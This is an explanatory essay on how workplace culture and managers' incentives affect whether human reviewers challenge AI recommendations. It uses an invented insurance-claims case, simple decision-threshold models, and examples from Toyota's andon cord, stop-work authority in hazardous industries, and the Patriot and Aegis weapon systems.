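# Challenging AI recommendations at work: organisational culture, managers' attitudes and the human check

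## What it means to challenge an AI recommendation

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions about people and money, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, whom to interview or which scan a doctor should look at again. Often a person, called the human check, must review the recommendation or may refuse it before it takes effect. A challenge is anything the human check does to question a recommendation, from asking for the reasons behind it to deciding differently. A human check who never challenges recommendations adds little, and one who challenges them badly can replace good recommendations with worse decisions.

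In an invented case, a claims officer at an insurance company is reviewing a claim for a burst pipe. The system recommends refusal because the customer reported the damage nineteen days late. The officer finds a hospital letter in the file whose dates cover most of those days, and she doubts that the system took it into account. She holds the file until the next afternoon so that she can ring the customer. Her manager, who has a weekly target for closed claims, sees one overdue file beside her name. In her review, he could call her diligent or say that she drags her feet whenever the new software is involved, and he can't tell from his screen which is right.

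### How the human check works

The officer's system compares data about a claim with patterns in past claims or with prewritten rules, and produces a score or a proposed action, sometimes with a confidence figure or a short list of reasons. The officer sees this output next to the file, and if she accepts it, the letter of refusal goes out. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, treats the time between output and effect as the critical time for human review, because a person can still prevent the harm then.

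What a person may do to challenge an AI recommendation varies from one workplace to another. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists overwriting the decision, changing the system's inputs and passing the matter to someone else. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes an arrangement in which staff can question a recommendation but a manager decides whether to adopt it. It also distinguishes authority from legitimacy: a company can require employees to follow a system they distrust, and employees can trust a system's advice without accepting that it should direct their work.

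Faas and colleagues group organisations' reasons for keeping the human check into practical, ethical and legal ones. The practical reason is that a person can step in when the system fails and can notice an inaccurate or discriminatory output, as the officer did when she read a letter that the system may never have processed. The ethical reason is that someone should be accountable for a decision that affects another person's life. The legal reason is that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines what that duty involves.

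Accountability can also be a way to shift blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher cited in the European Union briefing, calls the person beside the machine a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision, and the system's reputation survives. An organisation could keep a human check for that purpose alone and never give the person doing it the means to catch a mistake.

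People need the means to challenge an AI recommendation. Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a bad output, command of her own faculties (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or just under fifteen seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had the knowledge and the formal role, but still could not do the task in the way that seemed natural to them.

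### Four forms of challenge

The claims officer can act on her doubt in four ways. They differ in how much time they take and how visible they are to a manager, and a quick challenge can be very visible.

She can ask for reasons, perhaps by opening a panel that explains the score or ringing the team that runs the software to find out why late reporting counted so heavily. This takes minutes, and her manager may never hear of it. But she needs someone or something to ask. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, reports that workers had once raised questions and negotiated exceptions with managers and peers. After an AI system took over part of the manager's role, one worker missed those connections because there was "so much less interaction".

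She can delay, as she did. This may take her only one telephone call, but the customer and any colleague who needs the file wait another day. The manager notices the delay at once but learns the reason only if she writes it down. Holds also cause confusion when nobody knows whether they still apply, a risk that *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) notes for interventions in general.

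Escalating means handing the question to someone with more authority or expertise, such as a senior adjuster. It takes two people's time and reveals the employee's doubt to a colleague, who may also be her evaluator, the person who judges, pays or promotes her. But if the claim later proves fraudulent, she is partly protected because she did not decide alone.

Finally, she can override the recommendation and pay the claim. This may be the quickest of the four, taking seconds if the software demands no justification, but it can leave the most durable trace. Where the software logs both the recommendation and the decision, the record shows a recommendation to refuse, her decision to pay, and her name. Overrides are much easier to count than the questions people ask each other in the corridor, so an organisation that looks only at overrides will miss a large part of the challenging that goes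 on.

Counts of interventions need interpreting. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* makes management responsible for evaluating whether interventions were reasonable and considering whether one kind happens so often that it would be better to reconfigure the system. If ten officers all hold claims that customers reported late because they were in hospital, the fault is more likely to be in how the system treats late reports than in the officers.

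### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting errors: people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and people act on wrong advice. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, and summarised in the European Union briefing, shows the second error. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

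Agreement with a system does not by itself prove automation bias. Police officers in Durham, England, kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation when their force adopted a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. According to the European Union briefing, they frequently followed the score, but some may have agreed with it after careful thought. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, uses a stricter measure from an earlier review. The measure counts only cases in which a person first reached the correct judgement and then dropped it for the system's wrong one. This separates the system's influence from mistakes the person would have made anyway. The measure also requires the person to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, which the claims officer never does because "refuse" is already on her screen when she opens the file.

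Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The best-known demonstration is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some of them first watched a statistical model make fifteen forecasts and saw the true result after each. All participants then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

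Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They compare it to a driver who forgives her own bad choice of route but stops trusting the satellite navigation after one. Their participants had a few dollars at stake and no manager to answer to, so the studies measure private preferences outside a workplace. One person can show both tendencies at different times. The claims officer might accept the AI's recommendations on ninety files without reading them, learn that one refusal was a bad mistake, and then distrust the recommendations on the next ninety.

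### Speaking up, and the workplace around it

Organisation researchers use the term "voice" for raising a concern or suggestion with someone who can act on it. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, restricts upward voice to what employees say voluntarily to someone in a higher position, and calls withholding such input silence. Voice and overriding can each happen without the other. If the officer pays the burst-pipe claim and tells nobody, she has overridden the recommendation without using voice, and the system will go on recommending refusal for the next customer who was in hospital. If she follows the recommendation but tells her manager that the software seems to ignore hospital letters, she has used voice, but this customer still gets no money.

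Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished for speaking up. Edmondson (1999) introduced the team version of the idea in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describing it as a belief that the group is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Because it is a property of the team, not the individual, the same officer might speak freely in one office and keep quiet in another. If a colleague questioned the software at last month's meeting and the manager made a joke of it, everyone in the room learned that they might be ridiculed for doing the same. *Breaking the silence*, a study of workplace mistreatment, likewise says that psychological safety is shaped partly by leaders' behaviour, group norms and the history of rewarding or penalising people who speak up.

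Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, uses "organisational culture" to mean the values, beliefs, norms and attitudes that members of an organisation share and that guide what they do. He stresses that management can decree little of it. Rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, and convention largely governs that practice. Conventions are patterns of behaviour that a group expects of its members, and they develop gradually, in large part through informal talk.

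Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income between 2016 and 2019, shows how far working convention can differ from a formal rule. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices, but the European Union briefing reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

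### Careful challenge and reluctance to adopt

A careful challenge rests on evidence about the case at hand, whereas reluctance to adopt is unwillingness to use a technology whatever its merit in that case. Either kind of objection can be right or wrong. A careful officer may hold up a correct refusal because of a hospital letter that turns out to be forged, and a colleague who distrusts all software may reject a recommendation that happens to be wrong.

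Reluctance to use AI is common enough that managers have some reason to expect it. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in the United States. Among those who had AI tools available at work but did not use them, 46 per cent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 per cent were ethically opposed to AI and 39 per cent did not believe it could help with their work. These are reasons for not using AI tools at all, rather than for doubting a particular recommendation. The last may be a fair judgement about a particular job, so even employees who don't use AI are not necessarily being stubborn.

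People also don't always fit neatly into one of the two attitudes. Piderit (2000), in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence*, a review of research on organisational change, proposes that an employee's response has at least three dimensions: what she believes about the change, how she feels about it and what she intends to do. These can conflict. The claims officer may think the software is good for the company, feel uneasy about it, and intend to oppose it only on late reports. Even if she disliked the software, the hospital letter would be just as relevant. Piderit warns that the word "resistance" lets managers dismiss concerns that may be valid, and points out that people seldom object without weighing the possible consequences for themselves. Her argument is conceptual and predates today's AI systems, but it fits the held file well.

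To a manager, though, both attitudes result in a late file. Managers in *From Tool to Agent* saw non-compliance as a disruption to interdependent work, whereas workers often considered the system's output mainly in relation to their own immediate tasks. The officer is thinking about a letter that may change one customer's outcome, while the manager is thinking about the queue of files, and each view is accurate as far as it goes.

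The manager may also have a stake in the software's success. Ford, Ford and D'Amelio (2008), in *Resistance to change*, argue that the usual account of resistance favours the people who lead a change, because it treats those on the receiving end as irrational and leaves out what the leaders did to provoke the resistance. Ford and Ford (2009), in *Decoding Resistance to Change*, add that managers who see resistance as a threat can become competitive, defensive or uncommunicative. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* cites a study in which 45 per cent of chief executives said that most of their employees were resistant or openly hostile to AI. It also describes workers who keep their concerns quiet because they expect to be called obstructionists.

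Which reading is right depends on whether the officer would have held the file without the hospital letter. She knows the answer, or thinks she does, but her manager can only infer it from the note she left or from her other files. If she mostly holds claims where something in the file contradicts the recommendation, that suggests care, whereas holds spread evenly across all the claims the software handles are more likely to reflect reluctance. A manager with a weekly target may not take the time to check either source.

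The remaining questions are when people intervene against an AI recommendation and how managers interpret the intervention. How people expect managers to interpret an intervention affects whether they make one. The European Union briefing observes that operators may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it, especially if the system later proves to have been right.

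## The steps from a private doubt to a changed decision

A wrong recommendation is corrected only if four things happen in order: the worker notices the error, she acts on her doubt, her manager upholds the challenge, and the decision changes before it does harm. If any step fails, the customer with the burst pipe receives the same refusal letter as if nobody had opened the file.

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work. The four conditions that Faas and colleagues use apply to different steps. Knowledge and a clear head help the officer notice an error, motivation gets her to act, and the power to intervene determines whether acting makes a difference.

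Some officers may override the AI's recommendation on their own authority, so nobody else has to approve the override before the payment goes out. The manager reviews their overrides later, and officers will have that in mind when they decide.

### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of the AI system's wrong recommendations that the human check corrects. It is the product of the rates at the steps after the error:

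catch rate = share noticed × share of those challenged × share of those upheld × share of those changed in time

In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Officers notice 60 per cent of the wrong ones (30) and challenge half of those (15). Managers uphold 80 per cent of the challenges (12), all in time to change the decision, so the human check corrects 24 per cent of the errors.

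Now suppose that managers grow impatient with late files, and officers challenge only 15 per cent of the errors they notice. The human check then catches about 4 errors, or 7 per cent. If the company then trains officers to notice 90 per cent of errors, the catch rate rises only to 11 per cent.

| | Half challenged | 15% challenged | 15% challenged, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 50 |
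| Officers notice | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Officers challenge | 15 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Managers uphold, in time | 12 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Catch rate | 24% | 7% | 11% |

Even officers who noticed all 50 errors would get only 6 corrected if they challenged 15 per cent of them. If officers went back to challenging half of the errors they noticed, the number corrected would return to 12 without any training. Late challenges would also lower the total. If a quarter of the 12 successful challenges in the first column came after the letter had gone out, only 9 errors would be corrected in time.

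In a real office, changing one rate would change the others. Officers who see managers reject challenges will probably bring fewer. The extra errors that officers notice after training may be subtle ones, which they feel least sure about and so are least likely to raise. The catch rate also leaves out the 950 correct recommendations. An officer who challenged every file would catch most of the errors but delay hundreds of customers unnecessarily.

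*Beyond AI advice* (2026) multiplies probabilities in a similar way to calculate how accurate a person is when an AI system advises her. One part of the sum is the chance that she is right, times the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that she rejects its advice. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and she rejects half of the wrong advice, that part comes to 2 per cent of all cases. Another part covers cases in which she is wrong, the AI is right and she takes its advice. When the AI is more accurate than she is, a general tendency to accept its advice improves the result, so a low rate of challenge is not a fault in itself. The formula covers only the person's own decision and does not include the manager who is also involved in a workplace.

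### When a challenge pays for the worker

An officer who notices something odd rarely knows that the system is wrong. She suspects it, and has to decide whether her suspicion is strong enough to act on. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies signal detection theory to people working with automated classifiers. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is her ability to tell a real signal from noise, from her response criterion, which is how readily she gives one answer over the other. The best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome, so two officers with equal sensitivity can challenge the system at very different rates.

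A small model gives the officer's threshold. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the AI is wrong in this case
- d, the cost to her of raising the matter, such as time and an overdue file
- r, the penalty if she challenges and the AI proves right
- b, the credit if she challenges and the AI proves wrong
- s, the blame if she says nothing and an error goes through

If she challenges, she pays d whatever happens, gains b with probability p and loses r with probability 1 − p. Her expected result is p×b − (1 − p)×r − d. If she stays silent, her expected result is −p×s. Challenging is better when

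p×b − (1 − p)×r − d > −p×s

Collecting the terms in p gives p×(b + r + s) > r + d, so as long as b + r + s is positive, a challenge pays when

p > (r + d) / (b + r + s)

The units are arbitrary, because only the ratios matter. In an office where r is 4 and the other three values are each 1, the threshold is 5/6, or 0.83. An officer there keeps quiet about a recommendation that she thinks has a 0.75 chance of being wrong. In an office where r and d are both 1, b is 2 and s is 3, the threshold is 2/6, or 0.33.

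A worker can also lose by being right, perhaps because the manager chose the software himself and resents the proof that it failed. If b is −1 in the harsher office, the threshold becomes 5/4, and since no probability exceeds 1, silence is always best. An officer who is certain of the error loses 2 by challenging it (1 from raising it and 1 from the manager's resentment) and only 1 by letting it pass. A promise not to punish mistaken challenges wouldn't change her decision, because r plays no part once she is certain. She then does better by challenging only if b + s is greater than d. The values of r and b depend on how the manager forms his view of a challenger. In an experiment discussed later, managers cut bonuses for overriding.

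The blame for silence, s, is also smaller than it looks, because it applies only if someone discovers the error. If a customer accepts a wrongful refusal and never complains, nothing appears on the officer's record, whereas a file the officer holds shows up the same week. An officer who cares about the customer has more to gain from a challenge, and the formula can include that by raising b and s.

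A higher threshold lowers the catch rate. Suppose officers' confidence about the errors they notice is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They would challenge about 17 per cent of those errors at the harsher office's threshold of 0.83, and about 67 per cent at the lenient office's threshold of 0.33. If the other rates stay as they were before the training, the catch rate is 8 per cent in the harsher office and 32 per cent in the lenient one. The lenient office also gets more mistaken challenges, because an officer who acts on a suspicion of just over 0.33 will be wrong about nearly two in three such files.

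### The organisation's own threshold

Whether those extra mistakes matter depends on what they cost the organisation. A check is worth making when the chance of an error is above a threshold, which is the cost of checking divided by the loss avoided. If ringing the customer and rereading the file costs the insurer £60, and a wrongful refusal costs it £600 in appeals and compensation, the threshold is 10 per cent. In the example, 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, so checking every file would waste money, but any file that gives the officer a modest reason for doubt is worth a telephone call.

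In every case between 0.10 and 0.83, the insurer would want the check but the officer in the harsher office would rather not make it. The gap is smaller in the more lenient office, but it remains. If that office's manager removed the penalty and halved the cost of raising a matter, leaving b and s unchanged, the officer's threshold would fall to 0.5/5, or 0.10, the same as the insurer's.

The £600 includes only the insurer's loss. A customer who has to borrow money for the repairs loses more than that, and leaving this loss out also makes the company's threshold too high. The calculation also assumes that a check settles the question. Overriding without further checks is a different decision, in which the organisation has to weigh the costs of the two kinds of error against each other.

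### An extra loss for going against the system

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) starts from that weighing of errors. Its main example is a judge who can jail a defendant, which is the safe choice, or release him, which is the risky one. In the claims office, refusing is safe and paying is risky. Let c₁ be the loss from refusing a valid claim and c₂ the loss from paying an invalid one. An officer who wants only to minimise expected losses should pay if the chance that the claim is invalid is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

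McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss, Δ, which the officer suffers if she pays against a recommendation to refuse and the claim is invalid. This lowers her threshold to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). If c₁ and c₂, the losses from the two kinds of error, are both 1 and Δ is 2, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.25. She must then be 75 per cent sure that the refusal is wrong before she pays, up from 50 per cent.

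The main version of the model assumes that the algorithm's designer and its user agree on the loss from each of the two errors, and that the user interprets the recommendation correctly. Each may have information the other lacks. Only the user bears the extra loss, and only when she deviates from the recommendation and is wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such a loss, one institutional and one psychological. On the institutional side, a hiring manager can defend a disappointing recruit more easily if the assessment was favourable, and a doctor whose patient comes to harm faces closer scrutiny if she departed from the algorithm's standard. The penalty may also be lopsided. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released. On the psychological side, if people treat the recommendation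 as a reference point and feel losses from it more strongly than gains, the same extra loss arises even when no manager imposes it. A more forgiving manager could then reduce Δ without removing it.

The main result is that people follow the recommendation too often. As Δ grows, they follow it at least as often as before, and when Δ is very large they deviate only if they are practically certain. The organisation's losses rise or stay the same, because people stop using information that the algorithm lacks, such as the contents of a hospital letter. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none at all. The distortion can be largest in difficult cases, where people are likely to be wrong whatever they choose, and being wrong is safer for them if they followed the algorithm.

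In this version a person who is certain of the answer always acts on it, because she does not risk the extra loss. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed loss for any deviation from the recommendation, right or wrong. People may then follow a recommendation they know is wrong, much as the officer does when b is −1. In an organisation, paperwork for every override can therefore deter even a worker who is certain from overriding, which a penalty for mistaken overrides alone cannot do.

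Their proposed remedies change the algorithm and leave the penalty where it is:

- Give the distorting recommendation less often. If staff are afraid to go against "refuse", the system should recommend refusal in fewer borderline cases than it would if it were deciding alone.
- Add a "don't know" answer for cases in which the system is least sure, so that the person has nothing to deviate from. With this third option, some way of giving recommendations does at least as well as the person or the machine alone.
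- Where staff see a risk score, withhold it in the middle of the range. This destroys information and would do harm if people had no fear of deviating, but it can help when they do.

These are mathematical results, and the one about giving recommendations less often holds only when Δ is small and under further assumptions about the information each side has. A designer would also need to know roughly how large Δ is in a particular workplace. An insurer that knew its officers were afraid to override recommendations could simply ask their managers to stop punishing them for it.

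In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with the help of one of several recommendation algorithms, chosen at random. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. They outperformed both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone. This supports designing recommendations around how people respond to them, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a manager penalises people for departing from a recommendation.

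### Going against the norm, and regret

The prospect of regret may be one private reason people stay close to what everyone else does. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being newly hired at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The new employee could ask a senior analyst for help or use an AI tool, and knew which option either colleagues or a superior usually chose. Participants then read which option the employee had chosen and, in every case, that the client was unhappy. They rated their regret on a five-point scale.

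Going against the norm added 0.25 points of regret, and using AI added 0.89. The extra regret from using AI was about half a point smaller where AI was the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a superior made no significant difference. An earlier study by Bogard and Shu, on which the design builds, found that the norm mattered more than the use of AI. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that differences in wording and in the kinds of decision may explain the conflicting results.

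The group averages are more relevant to the claims officer. Among participants whose character asked the analyst, average regret was 3.13 to 3.28 where that was normal and 3.10 to 3.42 where everyone else used AI. Asking a human in an office that favoured AI therefore added hardly any regret. Almost all the effect of breaking the norm came from participants whose character used AI where others asked an analyst.

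The experiment doesn't show that challenging an AI recommendation is just as painless, because choosing whom to ask for help is different from rejecting an answer already on the screen. Participants who asked the analyst when the norm was to use AI often said the expert was to blame. An officer who overrides the AI alone has nobody to share the blame with, although one who escalates does. The experiment also assigned the choice and fixed the bad outcome, so it measured how people imagine they would feel afterwards. It didn't test how many would have gone against the norm or how a real manager would have treated them.

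### Hiding mistakes from a manager

*The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026), a discussion paper from the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, reports experiments on whether workers disclose their mistakes when a manager can fine them. In the first laboratory experiment, 264 participants worked in teams of two workers and a manager. The workers did sums and also named the colour of a word's lettering, where the word itself could spell a different colour. Each worker learned privately whether she had made a mistake and could disclose or hide it.

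The manager then chose between two projects. The ambitious one failed if any worker made a mistake. It paid each team member €10 or €20 if it succeeded and €2 if it failed. The backup always paid €4. Afterwards the manager could deduct up to €2 in total from the workers' pay.

Workers noticed every mistake but hid 34 per cent of them. Disclosing a mistake raised a worker's average fine by €0.18, but if the disclosure moved the team to the backup project, every member gained €2. Managers made that switch about 95 per cent of the time when they heard of a mistake. Workers' own reports therefore led to a correction for about 63 per cent of mistakes, and nearly all the rest did not because the worker had not reported them.

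A second experiment with 144 new participants raised the maximum fine to €12 and widened the gap between the possible rewards. Workers hid 43 per cent of their mistakes. Disclosing a mistake cost them €0.17 on average, which was not statistically significant. Higher stakes made no significant difference to hiding in either experiment. Keeping teams together, which only the first experiment tested, made no significant difference either.

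Fines this small can't by themselves explain so much silence. Workers may have left it to their teammates to speak up. In the first experiment, a worker who disclosed alone paid €0.54 on average, while one whose teammate alone disclosed paid €0.09. But in the second experiment, workers who expected others to disclose more were more likely to disclose too, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Sloof and colleagues suggest that people also wanted to look capable, even to strangers in a laboratory.

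That motive may be weaker when an AI system made the mistake, because the claims officer isn't admitting an error of her own by pointing it out. But her position is harder in other ways. The workers in the laboratory knew they had made a mistake, while she only suspects one and may be wrong in front of the manager who introduced the software. The experiments show that people can withhold useful information even when speaking up would be beneficial, but they didn't measure how often people withhold doubts about an AI recommendation.

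People's responses to imagined scenarios, including the one about the market analysis, may not match their behaviour in real situations. Before the second experiment, Sloof and colleagues asked 243 people to imagine managing a factory and setting a mechanic's bonus. Mechanics who admitted a mistake received an average of $674 when the factory's potential profit was $10,000, and $874 when it was $600. Mechanics whose machine broke down without an admission received much less, $377 and $408 respectively. In the laboratory, where the money was real, higher stakes did not have this effect on punishment.

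The managers in the laboratory also differed from one another. About half fined a worker who disclosed a mistake more heavily than workers whose team stayed silent and failed. Another 35 per cent fined workers most heavily when their team stayed silent and failed, and 16 per cent never fined anyone. Such differences would change how often people speak in the worker's model, which includes harsher and more lenient offices. In the laboratory teams that stayed together, workers hid between 33 and 36 per cent of their mistakes under all three kinds of manager. The figure for managers who never fined anyone is based on only four of the forty managers in those teams.

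## How norms about stopping a system affect whether people intervene

Workers learn the consequences of challenging an AI recommendation largely by watching what happens to other people. The claims officer knows who in her office is allowed to hold a file, whether anyone helps when she holds one, whose weekly target it sets back, and how the manager treated the last colleague who did it. She therefore has a fair idea of the penalties and credits in the worker's model before she opens the burst-pipe file.

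Car factories and drilling rigs have dealt with this problem for longer than insurers, because stopping them is expensive and failing to stop them can kill people. Their workers have an advantage over the claims officer because they can often see or hear the fault themselves.

### Pulling the cord at Toyota

On a Toyota assembly line, a cord hangs within reach of each workstation, and any worker who finds a fault may pull it. The andon is the signal board that lights up when she does. Jeffrey Liker, an industrial engineer, describes the sequence in *The Toyota Way* (2004):

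1. The worker pulls the cord. The board shows where the problem is, and the line keeps moving.
2. The team leader comes over. He has until the car reaches the end of that workstation, usually well under a minute, to deal with the fault.
3. If he deals with it in time, he cancels the signal and the line never stops.
4. If he can't, that section of the line stops at a fixed point, where the neighbouring workers have finished their own tasks.

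Toyota also keeps a few cars between sections, so that one section can stop for several minutes before the next runs out of work.

A pull is therefore mainly a call for help, and the stop follows only if the help doesn't solve the problem. A worker who finds a loose bolt only has to decide whether somebody should look at it, not whether it justifies halting a factory, so a fairly weak suspicion is enough. Within seconds the team leader shares responsibility for what happens next, including any lost output. In the claims office, by contrast, an officer who holds a file has nobody to share that responsibility with until the next afternoon.

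In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), John Shook, a former Toyota manager, describes what happened when the company brought this system to the United States. Toyota and General Motors opened a joint venture, NUMMI, in 1984 in a Californian plant that General Motors had closed. Most of the workers had worked there before. General Motors managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these people the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that the workers would be obliged to stop it whenever they found a problem. In return, the company promised a worker who pulled the cord that help would arrive within her job cycle of about a minute.

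The same people had learned the opposite rule under General Motors. Former employees interviewed for *NUMMI* (2010), an episode of the radio programme *This American Life*, remembered that the line was never supposed to stop, and one said that it kept running after a man fell into the pit. Cars left the line with known faults, which other workers repaired afterwards.

General Motors found it easier to copy NUMMI's equipment than the way its staff responded when a worker pulled the cord. In the same programme, Liker tells of a senior executive who ordered a manager to photograph every inch of NUMMI and make another plant look like it. But a photograph of the cord doesn't show that a team leader has time to answer it. If a plant installs the cord but leaves its supervisors with too many workers and a production target, a worker who pulls it stops the line and angers the supervisor, so workers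 soon stop using it.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on the recollections of people who were there. NUMMI also changed its teams, its training and its approach to layoffs, so nobody can say how much of its success came from the cord. No controlled study has compared plants that had both the cord and the response with plants that had only the cord.

Toyota's managers also saw a lack of stoppages as a sign of hidden problems. Liker recounts that a manager from General Motors proudly told Fujio Cho, then head of Toyota's Kentucky plant, that his department had gone a month without shutting down the assembly line. Cho replied that every plant has problems, so the department must be hiding its own, and asked him to cut the stock of spare parts to expose them. An insurer could likewise ask whether an office is hiding problems if no officer there has held a file all month.

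### The right to stop work in hazardous industries

Stop authority is a worker's recognised right to halt a process without first asking permission. Many oil, gas and construction companies grant it to everyone on site, including contractors. Some laws also create stop powers, which a later section covers. Having stop authority doesn't guarantee that a worker will use it.

Phillip Ragain and colleagues at the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, asked more than 2,600 employees in several industries what they did when they saw unsafe behaviour or conditions at work. In *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), they reported that employees stepped in about 39 per cent of the time. A common reason for keeping quiet was expecting the other person to become defensive or angry.

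That 39 per cent corresponds to the share of noticed problems that people challenge, which is one step in the catch rate. The figure comes from a consultancy that sells training in how to intervene, and it is based on employees' own estimates, which probably overstate how often they speak up. It also concerns colleagues' behaviour, and unlike a colleague, an AI system doesn't take offence when challenged, although the manager who chose it might.

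The title of Weber and colleagues' (2018) study of stop-work decisions, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, comes from a remark that sums up another reason people may not intervene. When a crew stops, everyone can see the idle equipment, and somebody has to explain the delay. If the stop prevented an accident, nobody sees the accident, so the person who stopped the work may never get credit. In the worker's model, the cost d is certain and immediate, while the credit b depends on proof that the stop was needed, which is rarely available.

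Workers can fear punishment for raising safety concerns even when company policy tells them to stop unsafe work. In March 2010, the risk-management firm Lloyd's Register interviewed workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico whose owner told every employee to stop unsafe work. Only about half said they could report risky actions without fear of reprisal. An explosion on the rig killed eleven people the following month, though the interviews don't show that fear caused it. The interviews covered reporting, not stopping work, but workers who are afraid to report a risk are unlikely to take the larger step of shutting down a well because of it.

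An organisation can also give workers a formal right to override a system but have a rule that discourages them from using it, such as a limit on how many times they can override it. Workers will then look at how their supervisor behaves to find out whether the right or the rule matters more in practice.

### Trust in automation on Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, and Aegis is the combat system on many US Navy warships. As ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes, both can select and engage targets themselves under defined conditions. Their crews have much less time to decide than a claims officer, and people can die if they act on a wrong classification or fail to act on a right one.

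*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the two systems as a case study of how organisations shape automation bias. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the study, concludes in its summary that organisations can use the same technologies differently, depending on their protocols, doctrine, training and certification. Choices in any of these areas can make people tend to trust the machine too much.

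The Army's approach came under scrutiny after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado and, later, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if the battery's crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

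The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion about training in its 2005 report on Patriot. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

Navy crews have more to do before a missile leaves the ship. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018). He describes officers who decide in advance which kinds of target the system may engage automatically and rehearse those rules before a deployment. They also have a switch that blocks all firing. Because crews practise withholding permission as part of the job, an officer who does it in combat isn't departing from the norm.

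The difference in culture is real, but other differences could explain much of the contrast. The Army designed Patriot's procedures around ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement, whereas an Aegis crew can often track an aircraft for longer. In Iraq, Patriot batteries also operated below airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the equipment meant to identify those aircraft performed poorly. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and lacked the communications that would have given it a fuller picture, so a sceptical crew in its place might also have fired.

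Two sources mainly blame how militaries design and buy these systems. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames flaws in software development and acquisition for several military accidents, including the Patriot shootings of 2003. It also discusses an earlier failure, in which Patriot's tracking lost precision during long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. *Machine Failing* concludes that a better Army culture could not have prevented that accident, and blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its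 software.

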